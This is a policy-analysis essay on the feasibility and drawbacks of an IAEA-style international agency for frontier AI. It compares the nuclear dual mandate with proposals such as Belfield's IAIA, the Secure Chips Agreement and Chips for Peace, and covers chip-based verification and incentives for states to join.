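# An international AI agency that both promotes and safeguards frontier AI: feasibility and downsides

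## What the agency would do, and the nuclear agency it copies

The proposed AI agency would be an intergovernmental organisation with two jobs under one charter. It would widen access to the most advanced AI, especially for countries that cannot build it themselves, and check that governments and companies develop it safely. Its model is the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), founded in 1957, which promotes civilian nuclear technology and guards against its use for weapons.

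Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time, and the systems that companies build on them. Because the frontier moves, regulators need a way to tell which models are on it. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (Belfield 2024), a Cambridge researcher's design for such an agency, uses compute, which is the computing power that developers need to train and run a model, supplied by advanced chips in data centres. When Belfield wrote, regulators were converging on a threshold of about 10<sup>26</sup> operations (single calculations by a chip) for one training run, above which a developer would face extra scrutiny. By his figures, GPT-4, OpenAI's 2023 model, took about 2 × 10<sup>25</sup> operations, ten thousand times as many as GPT-2. The threshold serves as a proxy for danger because a government can know the size of a training run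 in advance, while a model's abilities often become clear only after training. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz 2025), a review of 43 works that draw on nuclear history, defines frontier AI directly by its danger, as highly capable models whose abilities could pose a severe risk to public safety.

Promotion is the agency's work of widening access to AI through computing power, use of models, training and shared research. Safeguards are agreed standards for safe and secure development, and the checks that states and companies meet them. Inspection is checking of a data centre, company or model by the agency's own staff or instruments. A dual mandate is a founding charge that makes one organisation responsible for both promotion and safeguards. Nuclear specialists use "safeguards" more narrowly, for the measures that keep civilian nuclear material out of weapons, and this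 difference matters for any attempt to copy the nuclear agency.

### From "Atoms for Peace" to the IAEA

Governments first tried to bring nuclear energy under international control between 1946 and 1948, and failed (Goldschmidt, 1977, *The origins of the International Atomic Energy Agency*). The American Baruch Plan would have given an international body a monopoly on all dangerous nuclear activities. The Soviet Union rejected the plan, and one interpretation, reported by Hatz, is that it saw an attempt to cement American dominance.

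President Dwight Eisenhower reopened the matter in a speech to the UN General Assembly on 8 December 1953 (Eisenhower Library, *Atoms for Peace*). He asked the leading nuclear governments to give part of their stocks of uranium and fissionable material (the fuel of both reactors and bombs) to a new agency. The agency would store and guard the material, but its "more important responsibility" would be to put it to use in farming, in medicine and in generating electricity for the "power-starved areas of the world". He hoped that these contributions would also begin to shrink the stockpiles available for weapons. He recommended the plan because it could start without the "irritations and mutual suspicions" of setting up worldwide inspection. Promotion was therefore included partly as a way to get started before anyone had agreed on inspection.

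The negotiators put inspection back into the plan. Every power reactor makes plutonium as a by-product, and the Soviet Union at first cited this as a reason to oppose any agency that dealt in quantities of fissionable material unless states also banned atomic weapons. *Atoms for Peace* (Bechhoefer and Stein, 1957), by two American lawyers who had advised in the talks, sets out the drafters' three options. States could trade nuclear material without safeguards, in which case many of them would soon be able to make bombs. They could delay peaceful uses because of the danger, which would hurt living standards in a world that expected to run short of fuel. Or they could permit peaceful uses under safeguards, which is what the drafters chose. Belfield argues for an AI agency in much the same way.

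Safeguards took up about half of the debates at the final conference, and India led the opposition to them. Eighty-one countries adopted the agency's Statute on 23 October 1956, and it came into force the following July.

The bank never became the centre of the agency's work. Fischer, who directed the IAEA's external relations from 1957 to 1977, recalls that there was by then a glut of nuclear material, so the agency's stores would have had few customers. When suppliers did send material, they sent it under American safeguards, those of the European atomic community, or none. For several years the agency had, in his words, "no safeguards and nothing to safeguard". It took a long time to become the inspectorate that people now hold up as a model. Belfield finds this encouraging, because the first IAEA safeguards covered only research reactors and small power reactors, and an AI agency could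 likewise begin small.

### Article II

Article II of the IAEA Statute gives the agency its dual mandate of promotion and safeguards. Everywhere in the world, the agency must try to "accelerate and enlarge" what atomic energy contributes to peace, health and prosperity. It must also ensure, "so far as it is able", that nobody uses its assistance "in such a way as to further any military purpose".

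Article II has the agency promote atomic energy everywhere, but its safeguards duty covers only help that the agency gives, requests, supervises or controls. Article II alone therefore gives it no authority over a reactor that a state builds unaided. Joining the agency does not by itself subject a state to inspection either. Bechhoefer and Stein stressed that a state accepts safeguards through a separate agreement with the agency, usually in return for assistance.

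The words "so far as it is able" mean that the safeguards duty only requires the agency to try. A promise of success would have been hard to keep, because the agency has no means of seizing anything. The same two lawyers observed that if a state misused nuclear material, recovering it would ultimately depend on that state's cooperation.

The drafters left "military purpose" undefined, although some tried to define it. France proposed limiting the term to nuclear explosions and radioactive poisons, which would have allowed agency fuel to power a submarine. An Indian delegate suggested that a state with any military nuclear programme should get no help, since material supplied for its power stations would free its own stock for weapons. France never put its amendment to a vote, and the Board of Governors had to settle the question case by case.

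Governments still disagree about how to weigh the two sentences against each other. On the Statute's anniversary in July 2026, Iran's mission to the UN in Vienna (2026) quoted the promotion sentence and complained of the agency's "hyperfocus on safeguards". Iran has an interest in the matter, since the IAEA had earlier found it in breach of its safeguards obligations. But the complaint shows how an inspected state can cite the promotion half of a dual mandate when it objects to safeguards.

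### Three tasks, and who directs them

Belfield divides the IAEA's work into three tasks: developing standards, monitoring and inspecting, and promoting research, access and shared benefits. Each task has a different legal basis, and an AI agency modeled on the IAEA would need to reproduce those legal bases as well as the tasks.

The standards include rules for protecting health, life and property from nuclear accidents. They apply to the agency's own operations and to projects it assists, and elsewhere only if a state asks for them. *Why Does the IAEA Do What It Does?* (Hibbs 2017) describes how the agency sought from the 1960s to make its safety standards legally binding, but the Board never agreed. People had also expected the agency to inspect nuclear plants for safety, but it abandoned that aim during the 1970s because it had no treaty as a basis for inspections.

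IAEA inspections to check that nuclear material isn't used for weapons rest on the 1968 Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT), under which most states gave up nuclear weapons and accepted IAEA safeguards. Where safeguards apply, inspectors have access under the IAEA Statute "at all times to all places and data" they need to account for nuclear material. The IAEA (2025) reports that its staff carried out more than 3,000 inspections at over 1,300 facilities in 2024.

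The agency does most of its promotion through technical cooperation, its programme of equipment, training and expert help. The programme's legal basis is the general language of Article II rather than a treaty obligation, yet Hibbs calls it the main reason the great majority of members belong.

Member states direct all this through two bodies, the General Conference and the Board of Governors. Every member has one vote in the General Conference, which meets once a year and approves the budget. There were 181 members in December 2025, according to CNN's *Nuclear Power/IAEA Fast Facts*. The Board makes most of the decisions between meetings. It has grown from 23 members to 35, after decades of dispute over seats that Mayhew's *A Long and Tiresome Journey* (2026) traces through the archives. The outgoing Board designates the ten members most advanced in nuclear technology, plus the leading state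 of any region those ten leave out, and the General Conference elects the other 22. According to Bechhoefer and Stein, the Board has a strong position because the few states with fissionable material or large uranium resources were expected to supply most of what the agency had to distribute, and those states were sure to play a large part on the Board. Most Board decisions need only a simple majority. The Board also appoints the Director General, who heads the staff, with the General Conference's approval.

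The nuclear agency cannot force a state to comply. An inspector who finds a breach reports it to the Director General, who sends the report to the Board. If the Board agrees, it calls on the state to remedy the breach and informs all members, the UN Security Council and the General Assembly. If the state still does not comply within a reasonable time, the Board can cut off assistance and call for the return of materials and equipment. On the Board's recommendation, the General Conference can suspend a persistent offender's membership rights by a two-thirds vote. The agency depends on the Security Council for anything stronger, and each of the Council's five permanent members has a veto. The agency's own penalties therefore consist largely of withdrawing the help it provides as a promoter of nuclear technology, and they have little force against a state that wants nothing from it. This is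 one practical reason for giving the same agency both promotion and safeguards.

### Belfield's International AI Agency

Belfield calls the AI counterpart the International AI Agency (IAIA). He starts from the national rules for frontier AI that were taking shape in the United States, the European Union, Britain and China, and from AI safety institutes, government bodies that test advanced models and study their risks. He reasons that each government will want to know that its rules match best practice and that other governments are not undercutting them.

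The IAIA would help turn these national rules into common standards for safeguards. These would set the acceptable level of risk, the evidence a company must produce before a large training run, how testers should examine the finished model, and how well the company must protect it from theft. For protection against theft, Belfield points to a five-level scale from the research organisation RAND. He noted that in 2024 no company had reached the third level, at which it could probably keep out criminal syndicates. He expects companies to favour common standards too, because they would otherwise have to supply slightly different information to a dozen governments.

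Inspection would start with staff comparing what companies had published with what they had promised to publish, and with the safety institutes' findings. The agency could then add remote cryptographic monitoring, and in time its auditors might enter data centres to run their own tests. Belfield admits that this raises the same worry about confidential information as nuclear inspection does, and he wants pilot projects to find methods that don't accidentally reveal any.

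Promotion could include building up skills and computing infrastructure, and joint projects that use AI for public goods. Belfield insists that the IAIA would not try to prevent the development of frontier AI, but would promote it and make sure it was safe. His plan for building the agency is less balanced, because none of its five phases, which run from joint testing of models to data-centre inspections, is mainly about promotion.

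He also rewrites Article II, keeping so close to the original wording that it is easy to miss how much has changed. The IAIA would "accelerate and enlarge the contribution of frontier AI models" to the same three goods of peace, health and prosperity. It would also ensure, again so far as it is able, that nobody develops or deploys frontier AI "in an unsafe or insecure manner".

The new safeguards duty is much wider. Under Article II, the IAEA is responsible for assistance that it provides or controls, whereas the IAIA would be responsible for all frontier AI, whoever built it and whatever help they had. The new mandate also drops the original's central prohibition, on furthering any military purpose. As worded, it would let an army use frontier AI as long as the system was safe and secure, which may make the text easier for military powers to sign. "Unsafe" is also at least as hard to define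 as "military purpose", which the drafters of 1956 could not define.

The precedent is weakest on safety. Belfield says the IAEA monitors the safety and security of nuclear power plants, and he treats its safeguards as a model for AI safety testing. But according to Hibbs, the agency gave up verifying safety half a century ago, and its inspectors enforce a separate obligation to keep nuclear material out of weapons. An IAIA that inspected companies for compliance with safety standards would be attempting something the IAEA wanted to do but could not get its members to accept. To supply the missing obligations, Belfield proposes a companion treaty equivalent to the NPT, the Secure Chips Agreement, under which only states that complied with IAIA safeguards could import the most advanced AI chips.

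### Related proposals, and the question of the pairing

The idea of an "IAEA for AI" became widely known in 2023. On a world tour that June, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, cited the IAEA as a model for putting guardrails on a "very dangerous technology", according to RSIS (2023), a Singapore school of international studies. António Guterres, the UN Secretary-General, took up the idea, and Belfield also counts the Pope among its early advocates. Belfield concedes that none of them offered a worked-out plan.

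Afina and Lewis (2023), in *The nuclear governance model won’t work for AI*, soon objected that the comparison with nuclear weapons was distorting the debate about regulation. Belfield sorts the criticisms into three groups: that states do not agree on the danger, that AI is intangible software, and that the IAEA has itself failed. He replies that tests of new models will supply evidence on the danger, and that most assessments of the IAEA are favourable. He also argues that although a trained model may be intangible, training it takes physical resources. He calculated that if the trend of the past decade held, the largest training run of 2030 would need tens of millions of advanced chips and five gigawatts of electricity.

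That reply holds as long as frontier models need such facilities. Belfield acknowledges that his proposals would be "much less motivating" if better algorithms cut the need for compute or if developers could spread training over many sites. The reply also covers only training. Once someone releases or steals a model's weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, others can run it without repeating the training. Hatz notes that this risk has no direct nuclear parallel.

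Other proposals draw on different models. Rishi Sunak, as British prime minister, preferred a body like CERN, the European centre for particle physics, according to *Global AI Governance and the United Nations*. Robert Trager and colleagues proposed an International AI Organisation modelled on civil aviation. It would certify whole jurisdictions, while Belfield's agency would monitor particular companies and data centres. Cullen O'Keefe's "Chips for Peace" is closer to Eisenhower's proposal. Participating states would regulate frontier AI at home, share its benefits broadly and restrict the supply of key inputs to non-participating states. Klein and Patrick (2024), in *Envisioning a Global Regime Complex to Govern Artificial Intelligence*, doubt that any single institution will emerge and expect several overlapping ones.

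LawAI's *International AI Institutions* surveys this literature and sorts the proposals into seven models. One model enforces standards or restrictions, and another distributes benefits or access. The dual-mandate agency would combine these two, so its supporters need to justify the combination as well as each part.

Law and Ho (2023) ask that question directly in *Can a dual mandate be a model for the global governance of AI?* According to Hatz's summary, they conclude that software that changes fast and spreads easily is harder to monitor and control than nuclear material, and that no existing institution is suitable to copy directly. Their citations include two studies of the link between peaceful nuclear assistance and the spread of nuclear weapons. That link is the most serious criticism of the IAEA's combining promotion with safeguards.

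Can governments build such an agency for frontier AI, given who would have to agree to it, open their data centres to it and pay for it? If they can, what harm might come from making the same organisation responsible for both promoting AI and safeguarding it?

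## What promotion would offer, and why it might bring states in

A state that accepts inspection lets foreign officials go through its records and buildings, and gives up things it might have wanted to do. Supporters of a dual mandate argue that promotion can compensate for this by giving the state access to the technology in return. Governments agreed to a similar exchange in the NPT, and Belfield and others want to repeat it with AI chips and models.

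### The exchange in the Non-Proliferation Treaty

Articles III and IV of the *Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons* (text from UNODA, the UN disarmament office) set out the terms. Article III requires every member without nuclear weapons to accept IAEA safeguards on all the nuclear material in its peaceful activities, including material it produced without outside help. It also prohibits all members from supplying nuclear material, or equipment designed for producing or processing it, to any state without nuclear weapons unless the material comes under safeguards.

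In return, Article IV recognises an "inalienable right" to peaceful nuclear energy. All members agree to facilitate "the fullest possible exchange" of equipment, materials and information. Members that are able to must also help others develop peaceful uses, with due consideration for the needs of developing areas. Article III adds that safeguards must avoid hampering members' economic or technological development.

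In this exchange, the rule for sellers is a plain prohibition, while the duty to help is much weaker because it sets no amount or date. That duty also falls on member governments, which may choose whether to work through international organisations. A state that breaks its safeguards agreement therefore mainly risks losing what foreign suppliers would have sold it, plus a small amount of aid from the agency.

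The treaty requires only states without nuclear weapons to accept safeguards. It defines a nuclear-weapon state as one that made and exploded a nuclear device before 1967, and five countries qualify. Their promises include negotiating in good faith towards disarmament, but Article III does not oblige them to let inspectors in. The leading nuclear powers therefore never had to be persuaded to accept inspection as part of the treaty's bargain.

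An agency for frontier AI would have to do that, because the leading AI powers own the data centres it would most need to inspect. *The Open-Weight Paradox* (Gomes, 2026), a paper by a Brazilian government adviser, cites estimates that the United States has about three-quarters of the performance of the world's AI computing clusters and China about 15%. On those figures, about nine-tenths of what inspectors would want to examine is in two countries.

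Article X of the NPT also lets a member withdraw on three months' notice if it decides that extraordinary events have jeopardised its supreme interests. The article does not require the state to return what it acquired as a member.

### What technical cooperation delivers

The IAEA spent €137.3 million on technical cooperation in 2024, according to its *Technical Cooperation Report for 2024* (2025). About €75 million went to equipment and supplies, and the rest paid for people, such as visiting experts and trainees. Only about 5% of the money went to energy, compared with 30% for health and nutrition and 20% for food and agriculture. Malawi received the most of any country, €5.3 million.

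Developing countries value the programme highly. At the Board's June meeting, their main bloc called the transfer of nuclear technology to developing countries the agency's "main statutory function" (G-77 and China, 2026). It also praised the agency's work on radiotherapy, on controlling pests with sterile insects and on using isotopes to assess water supplies. An AI agency might win similar support if it helped clinics and farms as well as computer scientists.

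But the IAEA hardly uses this help to reward compliance. In 2024 it spent about €461,000 on national projects in Iran and €176,000 in Syria, although its Board had found both in breach of their safeguards obligations. Pakistan received €1.27 million and Israel €198,000, though neither has joined the NPT. A state can evidently get help without accepting the treaty's full safeguards, and can keep getting some after a breach.

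The agency's Statute partly explains this. Article III (United Nations Treaty Series) forbids the agency to make its help subject to political, economic, military or other conditions that are incompatible with the Statute. The Board may still cut off a state that breaks its safeguards agreement, but members dislike anything that resembles a test for receiving aid. At the June meeting, the EU supported the "demand-driven and non-discriminatory nature" of the programme (EU 2026). The G-77 and China objected even to making nuclear security (protecting material from theft and sabotage) a precondition for projects. The Board also has a humanitarian reason for restraint, because stopping a cancer project would punish patients for what their government had done.

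Technical cooperation is therefore a good reason to join the agency, as Hibbs found, and a weak means of keeping a member honest.

### What an AI agency could offer

Belfield describes the benefits of his agency only in outline, though he notes a French proposal for a "1% AI" mechanism to fund computing infrastructure in developing countries. *Chips for Peace* (O'Keefe, 2024) lists more benefits that states could choose from: subsidised use of frontier models, help in adapting them to local needs, computing capacity reserved for running them, training, and cash. Any of these might attract members, but a benefit gives a member a reason to keep the rules only if the supplier can withdraw it when the member breaks them.

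A buyer keeps the chips it has already received, but the supplier can refuse the next shipment. Belfield thinks this threat is enough, because each generation of chips is out of date within months or years and a company at the frontier must keep buying. The threat is weaker against a government that only wants to run existing models, because it can keep using older chips for longer.

Computing time is easier to control. If a country rents time in a data centre that someone else runs, the operator can cut off access the same day. The same is true of supervised model access, in which people use a model through its owner's servers and never receive a copy of the weights. However, hospitals and ministries may by then depend on the service, which would make the threat of a cutoff more serious for a government that breaks the rules, but also harder for the agency to carry out.

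The agency cannot take back a copy of a model's weights once it has shared them. Nor can it take back the training it gives engineers, although they will still need computers to use what they have learnt. It can withdraw a place in a joint laboratory, but published results remain open to everyone.

The agency could withhold testing capacity, meaning the staff and tools to examine models for dangerous abilities, but it would seldom want to, because testing is most needed in countries that have begun to cut corners. The IAEA faces a similar difficulty with the €20.6 million of its 2024 programme that went to safety and security.

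O'Keefe warns that a state could "defect from the agreement but still walk away with shared assets", such as chips and model weights. He wants benefits that empower the recipient but are also robust to its defection. These aims conflict more than he acknowledges. A country becomes self-reliant by having its own chips, engineers and copy of a model, and no agency can take back the engineers or the copy. Rented computing time is safe to offer because the country remains dependent on the supplier.

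### When a state would join

The decision can be put as a simple condition. A state joins when

*W* + *K* + *S* > *I* + *F*

*W* is the value of the benefits that stop if the state breaks the rules, and *K* is the value of those it keeps regardless. Both include only benefits the state could not get elsewhere. *S* is the security it gains because other states comply if it does. *I* is the burden of inspection, including the risk that secrets leak, and *F* is the value of the freedom it gives up.

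Once the state has received the lasting benefits, it keeps them whether or not it complies, so *K* no longer affects its choice. It then continues to comply only if *W* + *S* > *I* + *F*. A programme made up mostly of training and equipment can therefore give a state enough reason to join but not enough to keep complying.

The numbers below are in arbitrary units and are invented only to show how the condition works. The last two columns give the net gain from joining and from continuing to comply.

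| Invented example | *W* | *K* | *S* | *I* | *F* | Joining | Staying |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| State without frontier AI | 6 | 4 | 1 | 1 | 2 | +8 | +4 |
| Chip-importing state | 24 | 6 | 4 | 6 | 12 | +16 | +10 |
| Frontier state | 1 | 1 | 25 | 20 | 40 | −33 | −34 |

A state without frontier AI has little to inspect and no frontier programme to restrain, so a modest package of benefits is enough to persuade it to join. Joining adds little to its security, because larger powers will hardly change their behaviour in response and it benefits from their compliance either way.

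The chip-importing state is building large data centres with foreign chips. Inspection would be more intrusive for it, and it would have to give up some ambitions, but it also has a lot to gain from a reliable supply of chips.

The frontier state already makes what the agency would hand out. Its companies have valuable secrets, its armed forces may use the same models, and the rules might slow it relative to a rival. Doubling the promotion programme would improve its result only from −33 to −31. It would join only if its security gain rose from 25 to more than 58, or if the combined burden of inspection and lost freedom fell from 60 to less than 27. Raising the security gain that far would require convincing evidence that its rivals were complying too, while reducing the burden would require inspections that protect secrets and impose little burden themselves.

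Different numbers would change the thresholds but not the pattern, which follows from who has the technology. The further a state is from the frontier, the more attractive promotion is to it and the less it needs to be inspected. The frontier state might still fund promotion to get the others to join and comply, but it would need a separate reason to comply itself. That reason would depend largely on how Washington and Beijing see each other.

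### The Secure Chips Agreement

The main incentive Belfield proposes is chips rather than aid. His Secure Chips Agreement would develop in four phases from the export controls the United States introduced in October 2022.

1. The exporting states give every advanced AI chip a unique identity and record its transfers in a registry, from the factory to its destruction. Reports from six companies would be enough to start: Nvidia, TSMC, Alphabet, Amazon, Microsoft and Meta.
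2. They add a chain of custody, so that if a chip goes missing the last recorded holder is responsible. Auditors check suppliers and data centres at random. They would not need to count every chip, because a frontier training run takes so many that a diversion on that scale would probably come to light.
3. They require manufacturers to build controls into the chips. One control checks location by sending the chip a coded challenge and timing the reply, which takes longer if the chip is farther away than it should be. Another limits the speed of the links between chips, so that a buyer cannot join them into a large cluster. With remote enforcement, the chip slows or stops unless it keeps receiving a signed certificate.
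4. They refuse large quantities of advanced chips to any state that does not meet the IAIA's safeguards. A state that later complies can buy again.

The third phase could change the incentive most, because a supplier can withdraw the benefit of a chip that needs a fresh certificate, while a buyer keeps the benefit of an ordinary chip. In the terms of the condition, remote enforcement moves value from *K* to *W*. But Belfield expects the technology to take time to develop without harming the chips' efficiency or security, and O'Keefe cautions that nobody yet knows how well such mechanisms would withstand a determined and well-funded opponent.

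The agreement would also go further than the NPT, the treaty it copies. As written, the NPT's rule for sellers depends on whether the nuclear material is under safeguards, while Belfield's depends on whether the buyer's whole system for regulating frontier AI has passed the agency's test. A country's regulatory system is harder to judge than the status of nuclear material, and the judgement is easier to dispute.

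The plan needs few participants. According to Belfield, companies in the United States, Taiwan, the Netherlands, Japan and South Korea control the supply chain. Many steps in making AI chips have only one to three manufacturers, compared with 6 to 59 for each type of nuclear good with both civilian and military uses. Belfield thinks these countries would act because none wants to supply a "compute haven" where developers could escape other countries' rules. The controls would cover less than 1% of high-end chips, so most computer buyers would never notice them.

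He lists three downsides himself. First, states that cannot buy chips have a reason to smuggle them, find methods that need less compute, or build their own supply chain. Second, the agreement would divide countries into those that may have a powerful technology and those that may not, a long-standing complaint against the NPT. He expects that big importers such as the United Arab Emirates and Saudi Arabia might resent this. The third downside is tension with China.

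His main reply is that export controls already exist, so the agreement should be compared with them and not with free trade. China could not buy advanced chips under the controls of 2024, and the agreement would at least give it a way to qualify. This is a fair answer for China but a weaker one for countries that can already buy the chips, because the agreement would make their purchases conditional on accepting inspection. Exporting governments would control access to the chips, as nuclear suppliers control access to their exports under the NPT, and the agency would certify which countries qualified.

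### Chips for Peace

O'Keefe, who formerly worked at OpenAI, also makes access to chips depend on safety rules, but he gives promotion a larger role. His plan would oblige the countries that stand to gain most from frontier AI to share the benefits, especially with member states in the Global South, as compensation for the burden of regulation. He thinks recipients should take the lead in saying what would attract them, partly because some feel that the IAEA's aid has fallen short of its promises, and partly because China may offer technology on easier terms.

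The two plans also differ over enforcement. Belfield wants an agency that may eventually send auditors into data centres. O'Keefe considers direct international regulation of companies infeasible for now. His central body would issue standards, and members would write them into their own laws. The body's experts would do some inspections or evaluations, and members would review one another. A state that failed to comply could be expelled and lose access to frontier hardware and software.

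This requires less of a frontier state, which lowers both *I* and *F* in the condition, but it requires more trust. O'Keefe admits that his plan works best if private companies do most of the development and governments regulate them in good faith. Governments may be lenient with a national champion, and would find it even harder to police their own military projects.

His plan offers poorer countries more than Belfield's does, which makes it more attractive to them but also puts more at risk if one of them defects. Neither plan gives a frontier state much through promotion itself. Such a state would instead get a say in the rules and some assurance about its rivals.

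### Getting the technology without the agency

Both plans assume that a state outside the system would go without what it offers. But the American government has other uses for its chips. Carnegie Endowment (2025) described a US rule that sorted every country into three groups. Close allies faced almost no restrictions, countries under arms embargoes, including China and Russia, could not buy, and a large middle group faced intermediate restrictions. An agency's certificate would have been worth most to that middle group. But the Trump administration signalled that it would replace the rule, which was due to take effect in May 2025, with a simpler one.

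Two months later CNAS (2025), a Washington think tank, advised the government to tighten its controls and deepen technology partnerships with chosen countries, including the United Arab Emirates and Saudi Arabia, the two importers that Belfield expected to chafe. CNAS also recommended spreading useful AI applications abroad, so that other countries would feel less need for their own frontier computing power and would prefer the United States as a partner.

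A chip importer can therefore try to bargain with Washington directly. If such a deal supplied 20 of the 24 points of withdrawable benefits in the invented example, the importer's gain from joining would fall from +16 to −4, and it would stay out. Washington could prevent this by requiring the agency's approval in every deal, but it would then give up a bargaining tool to strengthen an international body. The Secure Chips Agreement depends on Washington's willingness to do so at least as much as on any chip technology.

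Smuggling is another way around export controls. Gomes reports that by December 2025 the US Department of Justice had broken up a network that smuggled at least $160 million worth of controlled Nvidia chips between October 2024 and May 2025. Belfield had judged in 2024 that diversion was small. By his estimates, a cluster for training a model of the GPT-5 generation would cost at least $1 billion, far more than these chips were worth. But the chips would have been enough for a great deal of work with existing models, and they came from only one network, which the authorities happened to catch.

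Chinese production is a greater threat to the plan because it could give many countries a legal second source. Belfield thought in 2024 that an independent Chinese supply chain was years if not decades away. O'Keefe was less sure, and conceded that such a supply chain would seriously weaken Chips for Peace unless China were admitted. Even a chip worse than the best American one could have this effect, if it were good enough for countries that mainly want to run models and cheap enough that they would rather buy it than accept inspection.

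Open-weight models also weaken the incentive. Their developers publish the trained weights, so anyone can download, run and change the models. In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1, an open-weight model that it presented as a rival to the leading closed ones, despite severe restrictions on the chips it could buy. The Qwen3.5 models of February 2026 included smaller versions that people could run on their own machines. Gomes argues that such models are one of the main ways for countries without advanced chips to build their own AI capacity.

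Suppose that open-weight models give the state without frontier AI, from the earlier example, 5 of its 6 points of withdrawable benefits for free. It still gains 3 points by joining, because it wants the training and equipment. But once it has received them, it loses a point by continuing to comply. Such countries may therefore still sign, but free models may remove their reason to follow the rules afterwards.

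Running even a free AI model requires computing power. Gomes cites research by Lehdonvirta, Wú and Hawkins, who found in 2024 that only 39 countries hosted public cloud computing regions and that 30 of them offered specialised AI chips. The United States and China had 49 of the regions with such chips, and the rest of the world had 52. Running costs are falling fast, and the price of matching GPT-3.5, a model from 2022, dropped more than 280-fold in two years. But cheap access to someone else's model does not give a country the means to train one or to adapt it to its own languages and laws, and an agency could help with that.

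Gomes also argues that promotion would be useful even if it did not persuade more states to join. If governments restrict access and provide no supervised alternative, he argues, people turn to smuggled chips, foreign providers and private copies that nobody can check. Subsidised access in monitored data centres would let auditors see more of this activity. Part of his evidence is a survey in which 69% of organisations knew or suspected that their staff were using prohibited AI tools, which is only indirect evidence of how states would behave. The argument is still useful for a dual-mandate agency because it supports offering computing time rather than giving away hardware. People need computing time to run both open-weight and closed models, and the supplier can monitor it and cut it off. The agency would have to offer better terms than commercial cloud companies, which already sell computing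 time without requiring governments to accept inspectors.

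## What inspectors would check, and what the nuclear record shows

An agency must be able to detect when a state breaks the rules before it can respond by withholding chips or computing time. Inspection of frontier AI would probably follow the same steps as nuclear inspection. A state or company declares what it has, the agency checks the declaration against other records, inspectors visit, and a governing board decides how to respond to their findings. AI inspection would also include testing models, which has no close nuclear equivalent.

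### The inspection sequence

*Verification of Frontier AI*, a mid-2025 brief by the UN Scientific Advisory Board, describes a scheme in which a developer notifies its government or an international body before training a highly capable model. The company that rents out the computing power checks this notice before granting access. Belfield would also have the owners of large data centres declare them. Declarations reveal only what the people making them are willing to state, but they give the agency claims to check, and they make hiding a large training run a breach in itself. Governments could require declarations now. The EU, the United States and China had all introduced some self-reporting by the time of the brief, though the American executive order on AI is no longer in force.

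The agency would then compare the declaration with records that the declaring company does not control. The chip registry that Belfield proposes would show how many chips each site had received, and because one manufacturer, TSMC, makes about 90% of the most advanced AI chips, most of the records would start in one place. From the number of chips, the agency can work out the largest training run a site could have carried out:

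operations = number of chips × operations per second for each chip × share of capacity in use × seconds

A hypothetical site with 100,000 chips, each able to perform 10<sup>15</sup> operations a second and working at 40% of capacity, would reach the threshold of 10<sup>26</sup> operations in 2.5 million seconds, or about 29 days. If the owner declares no large run all year, the agency knows that the site had time for about twelve runs of that size and has to find out what the chips were doing instead.

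Inspectors could do some of their checks remotely. Belfield describes a proposal to send coded challenges to randomly chosen chips. A chip that fails to reply in time may be busy with an undeclared run, and the auditor learns nothing about the content of its work. The UN Scientific Advisory Board describes tamper-detecting meters that owners could fit to existing equipment to record power use and the traffic between chips. These readings show how hard the chips are working and how much they communicate, but cannot confirm what they are computing.

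Chips with built-in verification might do that. The UN's advisers expected such chips to take a few years to develop and install in sufficient numbers, so an agency could not rely on them in 2026. Experts disagree about whether they will ever work between rival states. The most optimistic estimate was that reaching production at scale would take two years and cost tens of millions of dollars, while the most pessimistic view was that it is impossible. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues, 2025) calls for a system that could halt large training runs, but acknowledges that some of the necessary hardware is not ready. For now, an agency could count chips and establish roughly where they are, but it would need the owner's cooperation to learn how a site divides them between training models and running them.

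Site visits require permission more than new technology. Inspectors could confirm that the chips in the building match the registry, that nobody has tampered with them, and that the usage reports are accurate. They would have to know data centres well enough to notice something wrong, and AI companies want to hire people with that knowledge. Brundage, in *Iran and the opportunities and limits of an “IAEA for AI”*, expects the ten largest data centres to be fairly easy to track, because each is a multi-billion-dollar investment. The largest hundred would be much harder, and the largest thousand harder still.

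AI safety institutes already test models, and Belfield wants testing during training as well as after it. A test can show that a model has a dangerous ability, such as helping someone carry out a cyberattack. A clean result is weaker evidence that the model is safe. Al Ramiah and colleagues point out that testers cannot look for failures that nobody has thought of. Testers also cannot settle the matter by looking inside the model. The UN's advisers judged the available methods inadequate for proving to another party how a frontier system works. In 2026, then, an agency could use tests to find problems but could not certify that a model was safe.

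The findings would go to a governing board, which needs a rule about what counts as a breach. The IAEA's standard safeguards agreement has one that an AI agency would do well to copy. The Board of Governors can act if the IAEA "is not able to verify that there has been no diversion" of nuclear material, even without proof that a state diverted any. Without such a rule, a state could protect itself by showing inspectors too little to prove anything.

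### Whether AI gives inspectors anything to inspect

Afina and Lewis think this approach rests on a false comparison. A nuclear weapon requires special materials, such as plutonium or highly enriched uranium, which are hard to produce, so controlling them physically prevents a country from building a bomb. These materials also have unique signatures that inspectors can measure, and even tiny traces can expose secret work. AI, they argue, is essentially software with many ordinary uses. They conclude that it would be difficult or impossible to contain, especially once developers publish their models, and that IAEA-style safeguards would not work.

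Belfield replies that inspectors can monitor how a frontier model is made even if they cannot contain the finished model, much as they monitor the centrifuges that enrich uranium. He expects the largest training runs to require hundreds of billions of dollars of cumulative investment by 2030, so inspectors would need to monitor only five to ten of the world's largest companies. The UN Scientific Advisory Board supports him, describing compute as necessary for frontier AI, detectable, countable, concentrated among a few actors, and possible to withhold.

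This is a good answer about the size of the target, but chips still differ from uranium in two ways. Data centres use the same chips to train models and to serve ordinary customers, whereas uranium enriched almost to weapons grade has few civilian uses and is suspicious wherever it is found. Nuclear work also leaves lasting traces. The IAEA is still investigating uranium particles from undeclared sites in Iran, which Western officials suspect came from a weapons programme that ended in 2003, as ABC News reported in *UN nuclear watchdog board reports Iran to the UN Security Council* (2026). A chip keeps no such trace of a training run it finished last month, so the agency would depend on records made at the time. At the invented site, a one-month gap in monitoring would be long enough for an entire run above the threshold.

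Better algorithms are a more serious problem for Belfield. Al Ramiah and colleagues expect any fixed threshold to become outdated as new designs and training techniques reduce the compute needed to produce the same abilities. DeepSeek's success with R1 under American chip controls suggests that developers can do a lot with limited hardware. If, for illustration, the compute needed for a given ability fell by two-thirds each year, an ability that takes 10<sup>26</sup> operations today would take about 4 × 10<sup>24</sup> in three years, too few to reach the threshold.

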